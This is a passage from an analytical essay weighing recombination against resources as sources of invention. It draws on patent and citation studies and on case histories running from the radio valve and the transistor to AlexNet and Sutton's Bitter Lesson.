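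Youn and colleagues conclude that invention comes almost entirely from combining existing technologies. The shortage of new patent codes is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The patent office applies codes retroactively, so a code it created in the twentieth century can first appear on a nineteenth-century patent that loosely anticipated the idea. A much better motor may also carry the same code as a poor one, so a component can improve enormously without adding to the count of new codes.

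With a steady rate of 0.6, the number of new combinations each year depends on the number of patents, and so probably on how many people are inventing and what they can spend. Weitzman's model predicts this once possible combinations have become plentiful. They clearly have, since the 161,000 codes allow about 13 billion pairs and the United States had granted fewer than ten million patents by 2010. But the rate would also be steady if patents had multiplied because better components made inventing easier.

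Inventors reuse combinations far more often than they would by chance. Youn and colleagues estimate that when there were 10,000 codes, random choice would have repeated a combination about once in 10,000 times, whereas 40% of actual patents reused one. Part of the reason is that the law allows patents on improvements. The pattern also suggests that inventors stay close to what already works. Jones's model depends on this kind of sorting, but the patents do not show how inventors do it.

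The distance between components has changed over time. Before 1930, about half of all patents with several codes drew them from a single class. That share fell to about 30% in the decades after the Second World War and has since returned to about half. *Inventing modern invention* (Hartog and colleagues, 2024) used 1.6 million patents, census records and surveys of industrial laboratories to show that teams and engineers began to replace craft inventors rapidly in the early 1920s. Hartog and colleagues argue that industrial research laboratories made this possible. New combinations became much more common on American patents between about 1920 and 1950. Youn and colleagues fitted their steady rate to running totals, which can hide such a burst. Laboratories cost money, so added resources may have produced more recombination in this period, but a change in how inventors organised their work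 could have had the same effect without extra spending.

### Unfamiliar combinations and larger teams

Youn and colleagues counted combinations without measuring how useful they were. Lee Fleming's *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search* (2001) had already measured the usefulness of 17,264 American patents by counting the later patents that cited them. Fleming treated patent subclasses as components and measured how familiar each component and combination was from earlier patents. Experimenting with unfamiliar components and combinations led to less useful inventions on average, but new combinations also had more variable results, with more failures and more breakthroughs.

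An example with invented numbers shows why the spread matters. Suppose that the usefulness scores of familiar combinations are normally distributed with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, while those of unfamiliar combinations have an average of 9 and a standard deviation of 4. An unfamiliar combination is then about 30 times as likely to score above 16. Someone who can afford only one attempt does better on average with a familiar combination. But if they can afford 100 attempts and need only the best result, they should expect that result to score about 19 with unfamiliar combinations, compared with about 15 with familiar ones. A larger budget can therefore change which combinations are worth trying, as well as how many.

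Brian Uzzi and colleagues, in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), studied 17.9 million scientific papers, using the journals that each paper cited as a guide to the knowledge it combined. For every pair of journals they compared the number of joint citations with the number they would expect if they shuffled the references:

z = (observed − expected)/standard deviation.

If randomly shuffling citations gives a pair of journals 100 joint citations on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and only 40 occur, the pair is unusual, with a z-score of −3. Uzzi and colleagues described each paper by its median pair and by its tenth-percentile pair, which is near the unusual end. Papers with a very conventional median and some unusual pairs were the most successful. About 9 in 100 of them reached the top 5% by citations, nearly twice the average rate. Papers that were unusual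 throughout had no such advantage. Teams were 37.7% more likely than single authors to add unusual combinations to familiar material, which is slight evidence that extra labour helps people to recombine.

Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans reached a less favourable conclusion about large teams in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). They examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014, using an index of how far a work displaces its predecessors. For a paper, let N_i be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, N_j the number that cite it together with at least one of its references, and N_k the number that cite only its references. The disruption index is

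D = (N_i − N_j)/(N_i + N_j + N_k).

The score runs from −1 to 1. A paper with 60, 20 and 20 later papers of these types scores 0.4. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports scores of 0.96 for the 1953 paper on the structure of DNA and −0.005 for the 2001 draft of the human genome. Hardly anyone would call the genome draft unimportant. It scores low because later authors kept citing the earlier work alongside it.

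Wu, Wang and Evans found that smaller teams tended to produce disruptive work and larger teams tended to develop existing ideas. The difference largely persisted when they followed the same people between small and large teams, so it was not mainly due to which scientists join which teams. Team size is one of the few measures of resources in data of this kind, but it describes how research is divided up rather than how much of it there is. The result gives a funder looking for disruptive ideas a reason to prefer ten teams of five to one team of fifty, but it doesn't show whether twenty such teams would do better than ten.

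### Combining ideas and replacing them

Li, Lin and Wu (2024), in *Can Generative AI Generate Breakthrough Ideas?*, object that breakthroughs come from competition between ideas. A breakthrough, they argue, replaces a dominant idea by doing the same job better, as Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's. They see no value in combining two ideas that do the same job, and they argue that combining ideas that do different jobs can produce something new but will rarely outperform either original. For example, a microwave oven with a television in it would be novel and perhaps useful, but it would not replace ovens or televisions.

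The longer paper of 2025 tests this on 41 million articles. Li and colleagues found that papers that cited more unusual pairs of journals scored lower on disruption, across fields, periods and team sizes. The result held when they used language models to measure the distance between the fields a paper cited. They also compared the preprint and published versions of 3,382 papers, and disruption tended to fall when the later version had more unusual references. Among highly cited and highly disruptive papers, 52% shared a field with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.4% when fields were assigned at random. Alan Turing's paper on computable numbers, a founding work of computer science, fits the pattern, since all seven of its references are to mainstream mathematics and logic.

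Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Scientists mostly cite work in their own field, so almost any reference would share a field with the paper far more often than 1.4% of the time. In the preprint comparison, the problem is that authors often add references when they revise. In Li and colleagues' example, the number rose from 18 to 33. Later papers are more likely to cite something on a longer list, which lowers the disruption index whatever the added references are about. The effect was also small, as the index fell by 0.0009 for each unit increase in atypicality.

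The result also depends on how novelty is measured. Lin, Evans and Wu (2021), in *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord*, reported that 61% of highly novel papers disrupted earlier work, compared with 36% of conventional ones. Lin and Wu later wrote the papers that found the opposite. Li and colleagues explain that the 2021 study measured novelty by the median journal pair, whereas theirs used the tenth percentile. Even the median pair is unusual in the papers that the 2021 study classed as highly novel, which made up only 2.3% of the total. A few unusual references in a conventional paper seem to be related to disruption differently from a reference list that is unusual throughout.

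A defender of recombination could accept most of these findings. An invention can replace its rivals and still be a combination of existing components. The light bulb replaced older lamps, and Youn and colleagues describe it as a combination of electricity, a heated filament, an inert gas and a glass bulb. In Jones's model, every technology is a combination, and people discard all but the best. Turing's sources were close together, but he could still have combined them. Li and colleagues themselves accept that all creative thinking involves some recombination.

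This reply works, but it makes recombination very hard to refute, since any new idea has some ingredients. The objection still counts against the narrower claim that drawing on more distant components brings more breakthroughs. Li and colleagues go further and suggest that entrenched ideas, rather than resources, limit disruptive science. They had no funding data, so this is conjecture. They also suggest that current AI systems, being good at recombination, may not easily displace dominant ideas. The citation records of published papers are weak evidence for this, and they did not test any AI system.

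### Easy coding, missing failures and unknown costs

Patent codes are almost bound to make invention look like combination. The finer the codes, the more of them an examiner will need for the same device, and a patent counts as a combination unless a single code covers everything new about it. Even an invention based on a newly discovered physical effect needs apparatus, which may need further codes. In *Identifying the sources of technological novelty in the process of invention*, Strumsky and Lobo used the codes to separate combination from the origination of new technologies, but any such division depends on how the patent office drew its categories. The figure of 77% is therefore weak evidence of how much existing components contributed.

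These samples mostly omit failures, because people seldom patent or publish a combination that did not work. Suppose that nine in ten unfamiliar combinations fail before anyone files a patent, compared with half of familiar ones. A hundred patents on unfamiliar combinations would then represent 1,000 attempts, and a hundred on familiar ones only 200. Fleming's comparison would look the same as if every attempt had succeeded, although each unfamiliar patent would have taken five times as many attempts on average. Potter recorded some failures, such as Wilhelm Ostwald's work on making ammonia, but only for inventions that someone eventually completed.

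Patents and papers also do not record what the work cost. Jewkes and colleagues could describe an inventor's means as limited, and Wu, Wang and Evans could count the names on a paper, but neither shows how much was spent. To explain the burst of new combinations after 1920, one would need to know what laboratories spent on each attempt, including the unsuccessful ones, and when the electrical and chemical components they used became available. Without both, larger budgets and better components explain the burst equally well.

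## Case histories from electronics: from the radio valve to chip lithography

For a few inventions in electronics, historians know both when the parts became available and something of what the work cost. One reading of these histories is that inventors made new designs cheaply from existing parts, and large sums were spent later to manufacture and spread them. The other is that large sums had already paid for the parts, which seemed free only to the people who used them later. Because the two readings put the spending at different times, dates and budgets can help to decide between them, as can evidence of whether anyone reached the same result with less.

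### The triode and broadcasting

A vacuum tube, or valve, passes a current between electrodes sealed in an evacuated bulb. John Ambrose Fleming's tube of 1904 had two electrodes and let current flow in only one direction, which made it useful for detecting radio signals. Lee de Forest made the triode by adding a third electrode, the grid. A small voltage on the grid could control a much larger current. Maclaurin's *Invention and Innovation in the Radio Industry* dates de Forest's patent application for the triode to 1907.

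The triode became important because of circuits developed about five years later, which Arthur and Polak use as an example of technology building on itself. In 1912 engineers combined the triode with other circuit components to make an amplifier. The amplifier allowed engineers to build the oscillator, which generates a steady wave, and the heterodyne mixer, which shifts an incoming signal to a more convenient frequency by combining it with a locally generated one. Together with other standard components, these circuits made continuous-wave radio transmission possible.

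The other components were ordinary, so the delay probably had more to do with the tube and how well people understood it. According to Linda Hall Library's *Lee de Forest*, de Forest did not understand how his tube worked and thought it relied on ionised gas. Edwin Armstrong, a student at Columbia University, gave the full explanation in 1913. He also showed that feeding the tube's output back into its grid would amplify signals and generate continuous waves that could carry a voice. Earlier attempts to transmit speech had needed massive alternating-current generators, which Armstrong could replace with a tube and a few connections.

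That is a strong case for recombination with few resources, and it even reduced the need for resources elsewhere. An amplifier could boost a weak signal as much as a million-fold, so transmitters needed less power, and FoundSF's *Federal Telegraph Spin-offs and Research Projects, 1910-1932* describes a radical fall in the cost of long-distance wireless.

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) brought large sums of money because it wanted amplifiers for its telephone lines. A biographical article, *Lee De Forest*, reports that AT&T also paid $90,000 for the commercial radio rights to the tube in October 1914. The first telephone line between New York and San Francisco opened on 25 January 1915. *Tom Farley's Landline Telephone History* lists 2,500 tons of copper wire, 130,000 poles and three tube amplifiers for the line. Before then, callers in New York could reach no further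 than Denver and had to shout to be heard.

At the San Francisco exposition that year, a sign on de Forest's booth claimed that his amplifier had made the service possible. AT&T maintained that nobody could point to any one spot on the 3,400-mile line as its secret. *Lee de Forest in San Francisco in 1915* (Lee, 2020) quotes both. The claims are compatible, since the service needed the copper line and probably could not have carried usable speech without the three amplifiers. Dividing the credit between the amplifiers and the copper poses the same problem as dividing a gain in AI between a method and the compute it needs.

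Radio needed many more tubes. AT&T's engineers used over 300 to send speech from Arlington, Virginia, to the Eiffel Tower in 1915 (Lescarboura, 1922, *Radio for Everybody*). De Forest's company still had trouble with quality in 1916 (United States Early Radio History). According to a contemporary account on the same site, manufacturers working with the Army's Signal Corps raised American output of standardised tubes to more than a million a year. One difficulty was getting a good enough vacuum, for which workers had to heat the tubes in electric ovens while running excess power through the electrodes.

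Some people were already broadcasting before the tube became a standard product. In February 1917, two months before civilian stations were closed for the war, a Brooklyn man was entertaining guests with weekday evening concerts by radio. Maclaurin dates the first regular programmes received on modern tube sets to 1920. The obstacle in the intervening years was partly legal. According to the magazine Radio Broadcast, no one company had held enough patents to make modern tube equipment. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA), formed in 1919, solved this by pooling them. Another article in the magazine reported that RCA had $25 million in capital and about 2,000 patents. Time's *Business & Finance* reported that several competing firms sold tubes after Fleming's patent expired in 1922.

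The first reading fits the triode fairly well. A few people with little money made the tube and the early circuits, and companies and the Army then spent heavily on making tubes uniform and plentiful. But within a few years AT&T and General Electric had laboratories working on the amplifier, and courts later disagreed about who had first made it work well for speech. So companies were spending money to improve the design as well as to distribute it.

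### The transistor

A transistor amplifies as a triode does, but in a solid. It is made from a semiconductor, a material such as silicon or germanium that conducts electricity less well than a metal. Early radio listeners used semiconductor crystals as detectors, pressing a fine wire called a cat's whisker against the surface. Tubes displaced the crystals around 1915, according to *History of Semiconductor Research*. Radar brought crystals back, because tubes fail at very high frequencies due to the gap between their electrodes. Technics History's *The Transistor, Part 2* (2018) starts the American story with a radar contract the Navy gave Bell Telephone Laboratories, AT&T's research organisation, in 1938.

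By then the idea of a semiconductor amplifier was common. Nelson (1962), in *The Link Between Science and Invention*, a case study of Bell's research, reports that many scientists had reasoned before the war that because a grid had turned a rectifying tube into an amplifier, something similar should work in a crystal. A theory of semiconductors published in 1931 already contained most of what they needed to understand such an amplifier. The inventor Lilienfeld had patented a design, though Bray (1997), in *A Case Study in Serendipity*, found no evidence that anyone had made it work.

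They lacked good material. Frederick Seitz, who led wartime research on silicon at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled that early radar operators carried several crystal diodes and swapped them until one worked. Much of the trouble came from using the crude silicon sold to steelmakers. Seitz (1995) explains in *Research on Silicon and Germanium in World War II* that the solution came from chemists at Du Pont, which he had been advising on white paint pigments. They took on silicon as a parallel project and were soon making it with only about one part in 100,000 of significant impurities. The Computer History Museum's *1941* puts wartime output of crystal diodes for Allied radar in the millions.

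Purdue University worked on germanium. According to *A History of Physics at Purdue*, by Gartenhaus, Tubis and colleagues, its first-year contract, for 1942–43, was worth $11,600, and the group had about half a dozen faculty members and a dozen students. Almost none of them had worked on semiconductors before. They added elements from much of the periodic table to germanium to see which made the best diodes, and their final report recommended helium and tin. Neither has any electrical effect in germanium, so impurities in the helium and tin must have been responsible. The diodes were still excellent and could withstand more than 100 volts in reverse.

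Bell Labs set up a solid-state physics group at the end of the war under William Shockley and Stanley Morgan. Nelson puts its budget at roughly $500,000 a year, enough for 20 to 30 scientists, of whom probably fewer than half worked on semiconductors. About 13 people had a major role in the discovery of the transistor at one time or another. If the semiconductor work took less than half the budget in 1946 and 1947, it cost under $500,000 before the first transistor, and $500,000 is about what the Army paid for the ENIAC. The stated purpose in the early project reports was to learn more about semiconductors, with no mention of an amplifier.

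Shockley did want an amplifier, and his first design failed. He expected the electric field from a metal plate to change the number of charge carriers in a thin slab of silicon, and so the current through it. The measured effect was about 1,500 times too small. In March 1946 John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the interior. He and Walter Brattain then looked for ways around the shield. Bray describes what followed:

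1. They filled the gap between plate and crystal with an electrolyte, a conducting liquid. This overcame the shielding and produced amplification, but only at low frequencies.
2. At Bardeen's suggestion, they switched from silicon to germanium, using material from Purdue.
3. They tried to replace the liquid with a solid oxide layer, with a gold contact on top and a fine wire as a probe. Brattain accidentally drew a spark from the gold and thought he had ruined the layer.
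4. He carried on anyway, with the wire just beside the gold. The current through the wire increased, but with a voltage of the opposite sign to the one they expected.

The gold was touching the germanium and injecting positive charge carriers, called holes, which the wire collected. Two metal points close together on bare germanium were enough to make an amplifier, the point-contact transistor of December 1947.

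Bray, who had been a student in the Purdue group, asked why Purdue had missed the transistor. The group had the same germanium as Bell and had already seen related effects. Bray himself had found that the resistance near a contact was 10 to 100 times lower than it should have been, because the contact was injecting carriers. His main answer is that nobody at Purdue was looking for an amplifier. The group also shrank after the war as professors returned to their earlier interests, whereas Bardeen and Brattain shared an office at Bell and talked constantly. They took Purdue seriously as a rival. Seitz heard from Bardeen that the two visited Purdue while Bell was keeping the discovery secret, and that Karl Lark-Horovitz, the head of the Purdue group, asked them for suggestions on making a triode from semiconductors.

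Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, two physicists from the German radar programme, also developed a transistor. In 1946 they went to work for a Westinghouse subsidiary near Paris, with funding from the French ministry of posts and telecommunications. Their laboratory was a two-storey house, with crystal growing in the basement. Riordan (2005), in *How Europe Missed The Transistor*, reports that Mataré had noticed during the war that the voltage on one metal point on germanium could sometimes influence the current through another nearby. In early 1948 he saw sporadic amplification. He then asked Welker for larger germanium samples, from which they could cut purer slivers, and by June the amplification was consistent. Bell announced its own device on 30 June.

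Some of these dates rest on Mataré's memory, and he and Welker applied for their patent only in August, after the announcement. Riordan still considers it clear that they had a working amplifier by July. IEEE Spectrum's *Brothers of Invention* emphasises that they managed without the resources of the world's leading research laboratory. Their costs at the house near Paris were presumably far below Bell's, but those costs exclude most of the cost of their expertise, which they had gained in a military programme that recalled more than a thousand scientists, engineers and technicians from the front in 1943.

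Bell also failed at first, despite its larger budget. Welker tried a design like Shockley's in March 1945, a few months after Allied bombs had destroyed his laboratory near Munich, and saw almost no effect. Shockley's group got the same result that spring. Bell later succeeded thanks to purer germanium, a few years of thinking about surfaces and a lucky accident. Bardeen and Brattain were able to use the accident because they were looking for an amplifier and recognised one.

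According to Nelson, an early transistor's performance was likely to change if someone slammed a door. Bell spent more on making transistors reliable and cheap to produce than it had on the research. Some of the delay had little to do with money. In early 1948 Shockley worked out a better design, the junction transistor, but it needed purer and more regular crystals, and according to Brattain, Shockley himself discouraged colleagues from growing them. Nelson gives 1951 as the usual date for a reliable version. In France, the government's interest shifted to nuclear power, and Mataré and Welker both left within a few years.

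### The integrated circuit

An integrated circuit, or chip, has several electronic components and their connections on a single piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby demonstrated one at Texas Instruments in 1958. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor designed a version in 1959 that was easier to manufacture. It relied on his colleague Jean Hoerni's planar process, which forms transistors in a flat silicon surface under a protective layer of oxide. Noyce ran the metal connections over the oxide, so one series of steps could make both the components and the wiring.

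The transistors, the silicon and most of the manufacturing steps existed before the chip. Texas Instruments had gained some of its expertise by hiring Gordon Teal, who had grown the crystals at Bell that Shockley thought unnecessary. Texas Instruments and Fairchild arrived at the chip within months of each other, and Fairchild was less than two years old, so the design apparently didn't require an exceptional budget. A good oxide layer also made Shockley's original field-effect amplifier work. Bell, one of the world's best-funded laboratories, had failed with that design for lack of this material. Bray dates the amplifier's revival to about 15 years after the first attempts.

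The integrated circuit was not obvious even after its components existed. Seitz writes that it surprised him, although the transistor had not. When Seitz asked Bardeen whether he had foreseen it, Bardeen said that the scale of the development had surprised him too, because he had thought of the transistor mainly as a better vacuum tube.

The Air Force, for its Minuteman missile, and NASA, for its Apollo guidance computer, became important early buyers of chips in the 1960s. Both needed small, light and reliable electronics and could pay for them. The military had already adopted the transistor for similar reasons. Nelson, writing when tubes still outsold transistors two to one by value, noted that almost all new American airborne navigation, bombing and fire-control systems used transistors. The orders for chips came after Kilby and Noyce had produced their designs, so they can't have paid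 for the invention, although the prospect of military sales may have encouraged it. Seitz says that practical development took about ten years and "much Federal funding", but doesn't separate purchases from research grants.

Suppose a chip costs $50 to make, civilian customers will pay only $10, and the cost falls by 20% each time total output doubles. Total output has to double a little over seven times, to about 150 times its initial level, before the cost reaches $10. Until then, someone has to buy the chips at prices no civilian would pay. A government that does so creates the civilian market. But if engineers would have found cheaper methods anyway, or if some civilian users, such as hearing-aid makers, would have paid more than $10, the same purchases only make that market arrive sooner. Sales and prices would look much the same in both cases. The first reading therefore explains the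 chip's design well, but the later money may have done more than "spread" the chip.

### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Chipmakers print circuit patterns on silicon with light, a process called photolithography. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of the wavelength used in the previous generation. Glass and air absorb this light, so the machines have to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Researchers were printing simple patterns with EUV light in the 1980s, but chipmakers began using it for high-volume production only around 2019. The Dutch company ASML, the only one to sell production machines, spent billions of euros on development, with help from its largest customers.

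Jones uses the most advanced lithography machines as an example of recombination, alongside Gutenberg's printing press. He cites a report that they weigh 180 tons and combine inputs from 5,000 suppliers, including robotic arms and extraordinarily smooth mirrors. The machines are combinations, but not only of existing components. Gutenberg could find a wine press in use nearby, whereas nobody sold mirrors for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography before there were EUV machines, so someone had to pay a supplier to develop the mirrors with no other large market in view.

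The large number of suppliers is one reason for the expense. If a machine needs 5,000 inputs and each independently has a 99.9% chance of being good enough, there is only a 0.7% chance that they all are. Raising each input's chance to 99.99% raises the combined chance to 61%. Real suppliers are not independent and engineers can design around a weak part, but the calculation shows how a project can spend a great deal improving parts that already nearly work.

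Of the four cases, this one fits the second reading best. The principle was about 30 years old when production began, and most of the time and money went into the parts. But the light source remained too weak for production for years, even though several companies were paying to improve it. Nikon, a Japanese rival with long experience of lithography, built experimental EUV machines but never brought one to market, so there is no example of a company succeeding with fewer resources.

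### How earlier spending supplies later parts

Bell's research budget understates the cost of the transistor. Bell's scientists had Purdue's germanium in 1947 because the American government had paid to improve radar during the war. Similarly, ENIAC's builders could treat tubes as ordinary parts because telephone companies, radio manufacturers and the Signal Corps had already paid to make them uniform and plentiful, and the early patents had expired.

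It is unclear how much of that earlier spending to count toward the cost of the transistor. The Allies would have paid for radar even if no one had gone on to make a transistor, so the wartime work added almost nothing to Bell's costs. Without the war, though, Bell or someone else would have had to pay for pure germanium or wait for it. A forecaster who extrapolates from the low cost of the last step therefore assumes that other people will keep paying for the components for their own reasons.

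Parts also need continued spending to remain useful. Du Pont's silicon was good enough for radar diodes but not for later transistors, and Du Pont chose not to refine it further. Wartime and modern silicon would both appear as "silicon" in a list of components, but modern electronics needs material pure to about one part in a billion, or 10,000 times purer than the wartime silicon, according to Invention & Technology's *The Pure Stuff*.

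This argument has limits. Radar money paid for good germanium in Indiana, in Germany and at Bell, but several years passed before anyone made a transistor. Spending on parts made the invention possible but did not determine who would make it or when. The same reasoning can also extend back indefinitely, because the radar programmes started from the crystal detectors of early radio. Mataré had built crystal sets as a teenager. The transistor's apparent source therefore depends on where a history begins: existing parts in 1945, a Navy contract in 1938, or hobbyists in the 1920s.

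### Cases chosen because they succeeded

All four inventions have histories because they worked and became important. Nelson warned against generalising confidently from one case, though he thought several other histories of basic research showed much the same pattern. Arthur based his account of recombination on a dozen to twenty technologies, which is a better sample, but those technologies also worked, so their parts were bound to have been available.

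Studying only successes also distorts the evidence about funding. Suppose five of six famous inventions came from well-funded groups. If equal numbers of well-funded and poorly funded groups were trying, funding made success five times as likely, but if five-sixths of the groups were well funded, it made no difference. We can't tell which is true from the histories of the six inventions alone.

The failures in these histories are more informative. Shockley had money and a clear goal for his field-effect design but lacked a good semiconductor surface, while the Purdue group had the germanium but not the goal. These failures count against the view that parts or money alone would have been enough, though historians recorded them only because related work succeeded.

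Selection also affects the cost estimate. In Nelson's account, James Fisk, the president of Bell Labs, said that of a thousand scientific problems, perhaps a hundred would be interesting and only one or two truly rewarding. The transistor was one of the rewarding ones, and its history alone leaves out the cost of less successful projects. If ten projects of that size were needed for each comparable success, the average cost of a transistor-sized discovery would be about $5 million rather than $500,000.

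## Case histories from computers and neural networks

After the integrated circuit, a computer manufacturer could buy most of its components from companies that also sold them to many other customers. Gordon Bell, who ran engineering at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), described the effect in a draft book chapter, *Technology Push* (Bell, 1978). He considered the number of circuits on a chip the most important figure for a designer, because it largely determined which functions would become available next. The first processors on a chip handled four bits at a time, and 8-bit and 16-bit versions followed as chips became denser. The published book, *Computer Engineering*, explains that single chips replaced entire circuit modules, which drastically reduced the size of computers. But a component could exist before it was worth using. DEC ignored the earliest integrated circuits because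 they were no better than the separate transistors it already had.

Bell advised engineers to avoid designing their own chips, which he compared to looking for a sand pit when one could buy bricks. Computers made from standard parts could still perform well. Seymour Cray built the fastest computers of the time without custom logic chips, by packing standard ones tightly and cooling them with freon. However, standard parts were cheap only because many other people bought them. In a section of the same draft, Bell's colleague Craig Mudge pointed out that each increase in density made chips more specialised, which shrank the market for each design and raised its price. The microprocessor was one solution, because customers could program the same chip for different jobs.

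Magnetic core memory, which stored bits in small magnetic rings, is Bell's best evidence that effort mattered as well as design. It was the main kind of computer memory for about 15 years, despite several challengers. Bell thought that accumulated investment had protected it, and that semiconductors finally replaced it because companies put more development work into them. This is an insider's judgement, and he gives no spending figures to support it.

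### The IBM PC and small disk drives

IBM followed something like Bell's advice with its Personal Computer, released in August 1981. A small group in Florida developed it in about a year, using an Intel 8088 processor, Tandon floppy-disk drives and a Microsoft operating system. Microsoft had bought the basis of that system from a small firm in Seattle. Intel had been making microprocessors since 1971, when it produced the first one for Busicom, a Japanese calculator company. IBM's year of work followed about a decade of spending by Intel and its customers.

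Anyone could buy the parts of the IBM PC, so other companies could copy it. Compaq announced a compatible computer in 1982, after writing its own version of the one important piece of software that IBM kept proprietary. IBM's reputation and sales force, which it had spent decades building, probably did more than the parts to make its design the standard.

Clayton Christensen described a similar pattern in disk drives in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). Established manufacturers usually led in developing new components, such as thin-film recording heads. New companies led most of the moves to smaller drives, mainly by arranging proven components more simply. The heads, disks and motors came from designs that IBM and others had paid to develop for larger machines. Early 5.25-inch drives held about 10 megabytes, which was too little for minicomputers but enough for the new desktop computers.

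According to Christensen, engineers at the established companies had often built prototypes of the smaller drives, so those companies had both the parts and the money, but their existing customers didn't want the drives. As in Arthur and Polak's simulation, a new combination survived only once someone needed it. The historian Jill Lepore later disputed how badly the established companies did, which weakens Christensen's account of who won but matters less for his description of the components.

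### AlexNet

AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012, is probably the most useful case in AI because its makers recorded both its parts and the computing time it took. It is a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple units called neurons. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it to sort photographs into 1,000 categories and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates the older parts, and the AlexNet paper cites sources for the newer ones.

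| Part | Date | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1963, rediscovered in 1976 and 1988 | Calculates how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error |
| Convolutional network | 1982, combined with backpropagation in 1989 | Applies the same small filters across a whole image |
| Graphics processor (GPU) | 1970s, used for neural networks from the 2000s | Performs many simple calculations at once |
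| ImageNet | 2009 | Supplies millions of labelled photographs |
| Rectified linear unit | 2010 | Replaces an older formula for a neuron's output, which speeds up training |
| Dropout | 2012 | Switches off random neurons during training, so that the network memorises less |

Training took five to six days on two video-game GPUs, which cost about $500 each when they came out. The network went through 1.2 million images roughly 90 times, or 108 million images. Passing one image through the network takes about 1.4 billion operations, and training on that image typically takes three times as many because the program also has to calculate the adjustments. The total is about 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP.

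Krizhevsky and colleagues had written fast GPU code for convolution, and their network was one of the largest of its kind. It was too big for the memory of one GPU, so they split it across the two, which exchanged data only at certain layers. The winning entry had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, where an error means that the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. That entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on a larger set of 15 million images. The single network that took under a week had an error rate of 18.2%, so it accounts for 8 points of the 10.9-point lead, and extra compute and data account for the rest.

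Some of the individual changes had small effects. Halving the number of filters in each convolutional layer, which made the network small enough for one GPU, raised the error rate by 1.2 points. Leaving out a step that rescales the neurons' outputs also raised it by 1.2 points, and changing how the network pooled neighbouring outputs raised it by 0.3. The rectified linear units mattered more for training speed. In a smaller test, a network with these units reached a given error six times faster than one with the older formula, and Krizhevsky and colleagues say they could not otherwise have experimented with such large networks.

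### Why not in 2002?

Backpropagation and convolutional networks were both available in 2002, and Hooker attributes most of the delay in their success to hardware. Ordinary processors were good at long sequences of varied instructions, but neural networks mostly need large numbers of multiplications done in parallel. In Hooker's example, a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs, which are chips suited to parallel calculation.

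By a rough estimate, training AlexNet once in 2002, ten years early, would have taken almost five years on a desktop computer that sustained 3 billion operations a second, a good speed at the time. A rich laboratory could have afforded fifty such computers, which would have finished in about five weeks if they shared the work perfectly. But researchers need many attempts to find a network that works. A hundred runs would have taken the fifty computers nearly ten years, compared with about a year and a half on the two GPUs used in 2012. The lack of compute for repeated experiments was therefore probably a bigger obstacle than the lack of compute for a single training run.

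Large sets of labelled images were also missing. Krizhevsky and colleagues note that until recently such sets had contained only tens of thousands of images. ImageNet's creators collected photographs from the web and paid people to label them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks that opened in 2005. Someone could have hired labellers in 2002, but fewer photographs were online, and few people had reason to expect a million labels to be worth the money.

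Rectified linear units and dropout were not yet used in these networks either, although neither needed new hardware. So at least three things changed between 2002 and 2012: parallel computing became cheaper, a much larger dataset became available, and a few new methods came into use. We can't tell from AlexNet's history how well any two of these would have worked without the third.

### The Bitter Lesson

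Many AI researchers draw a stronger conclusion from cases like this. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), argued that 70 years of AI research favour general methods that can use more and more computation. He thought researchers had repeatedly made the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. This was satisfying and helped at first, but the gains later levelled off, and simpler approaches that used more computation overtook their programs.

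His examples come from four fields:

- In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game.
- In Go, researchers spent years trying to avoid search. Success came about 20 years after chess, from search combined with learning by self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself.
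- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract in a competition in the 1970s. Deep learning later went further in the same direction.
- In vision, older programs looked for edges or other features that people had designed. Convolutional networks replaced them.

Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if the available computation were fixed, but its cost falls so quickly that much more becomes available soon after a typical project ends. In this argument, scale therefore comes mainly from progress in chips, which Bell would have counted as better components, rather than from larger AI budgets.

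Sutton's argument requires more than cheap computation. If built-in knowledge improves a chess program as much as eight times more compute would, and compute per dollar doubles every two years, a program without the knowledge catches up with today's program in six years. But the program with the knowledge can use the new computers too, and if its advantage is still eightfold, it is still ahead. For Sutton to be right, the advantage must shrink with scale or become a handicap, and he says it does. His examples are consistent with this, but he has no measurements, and only later regressions on chess and Go quantified the effect of computing power.

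The winning systems also contained more human knowledge than Sutton's summary suggests. IBM's Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, judged positions with rules that its team had refined with grandmasters' help. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that a network for recognising objects should have "lots of prior knowledge", because even ImageNet was too small to specify the whole problem. They chose a convolutional network partly because it makes strong and mostly correct assumptions about images, such as that nearby pixels are related. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision systems keep convolution and some other built-in assumptions. His lesson is better read as advice to build in a few broad assumptions rather than many specific ones.

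Another weakness is that Sutton chose fields where search and learning had won. A fair test would also count general methods that received a lot of computation and failed, but the essay includes none. The lesson is still useful as a warning to researchers deciding what to work on, but it doesn't show that adding compute to a given method will keep producing progress.

### Suitable hardware and new data

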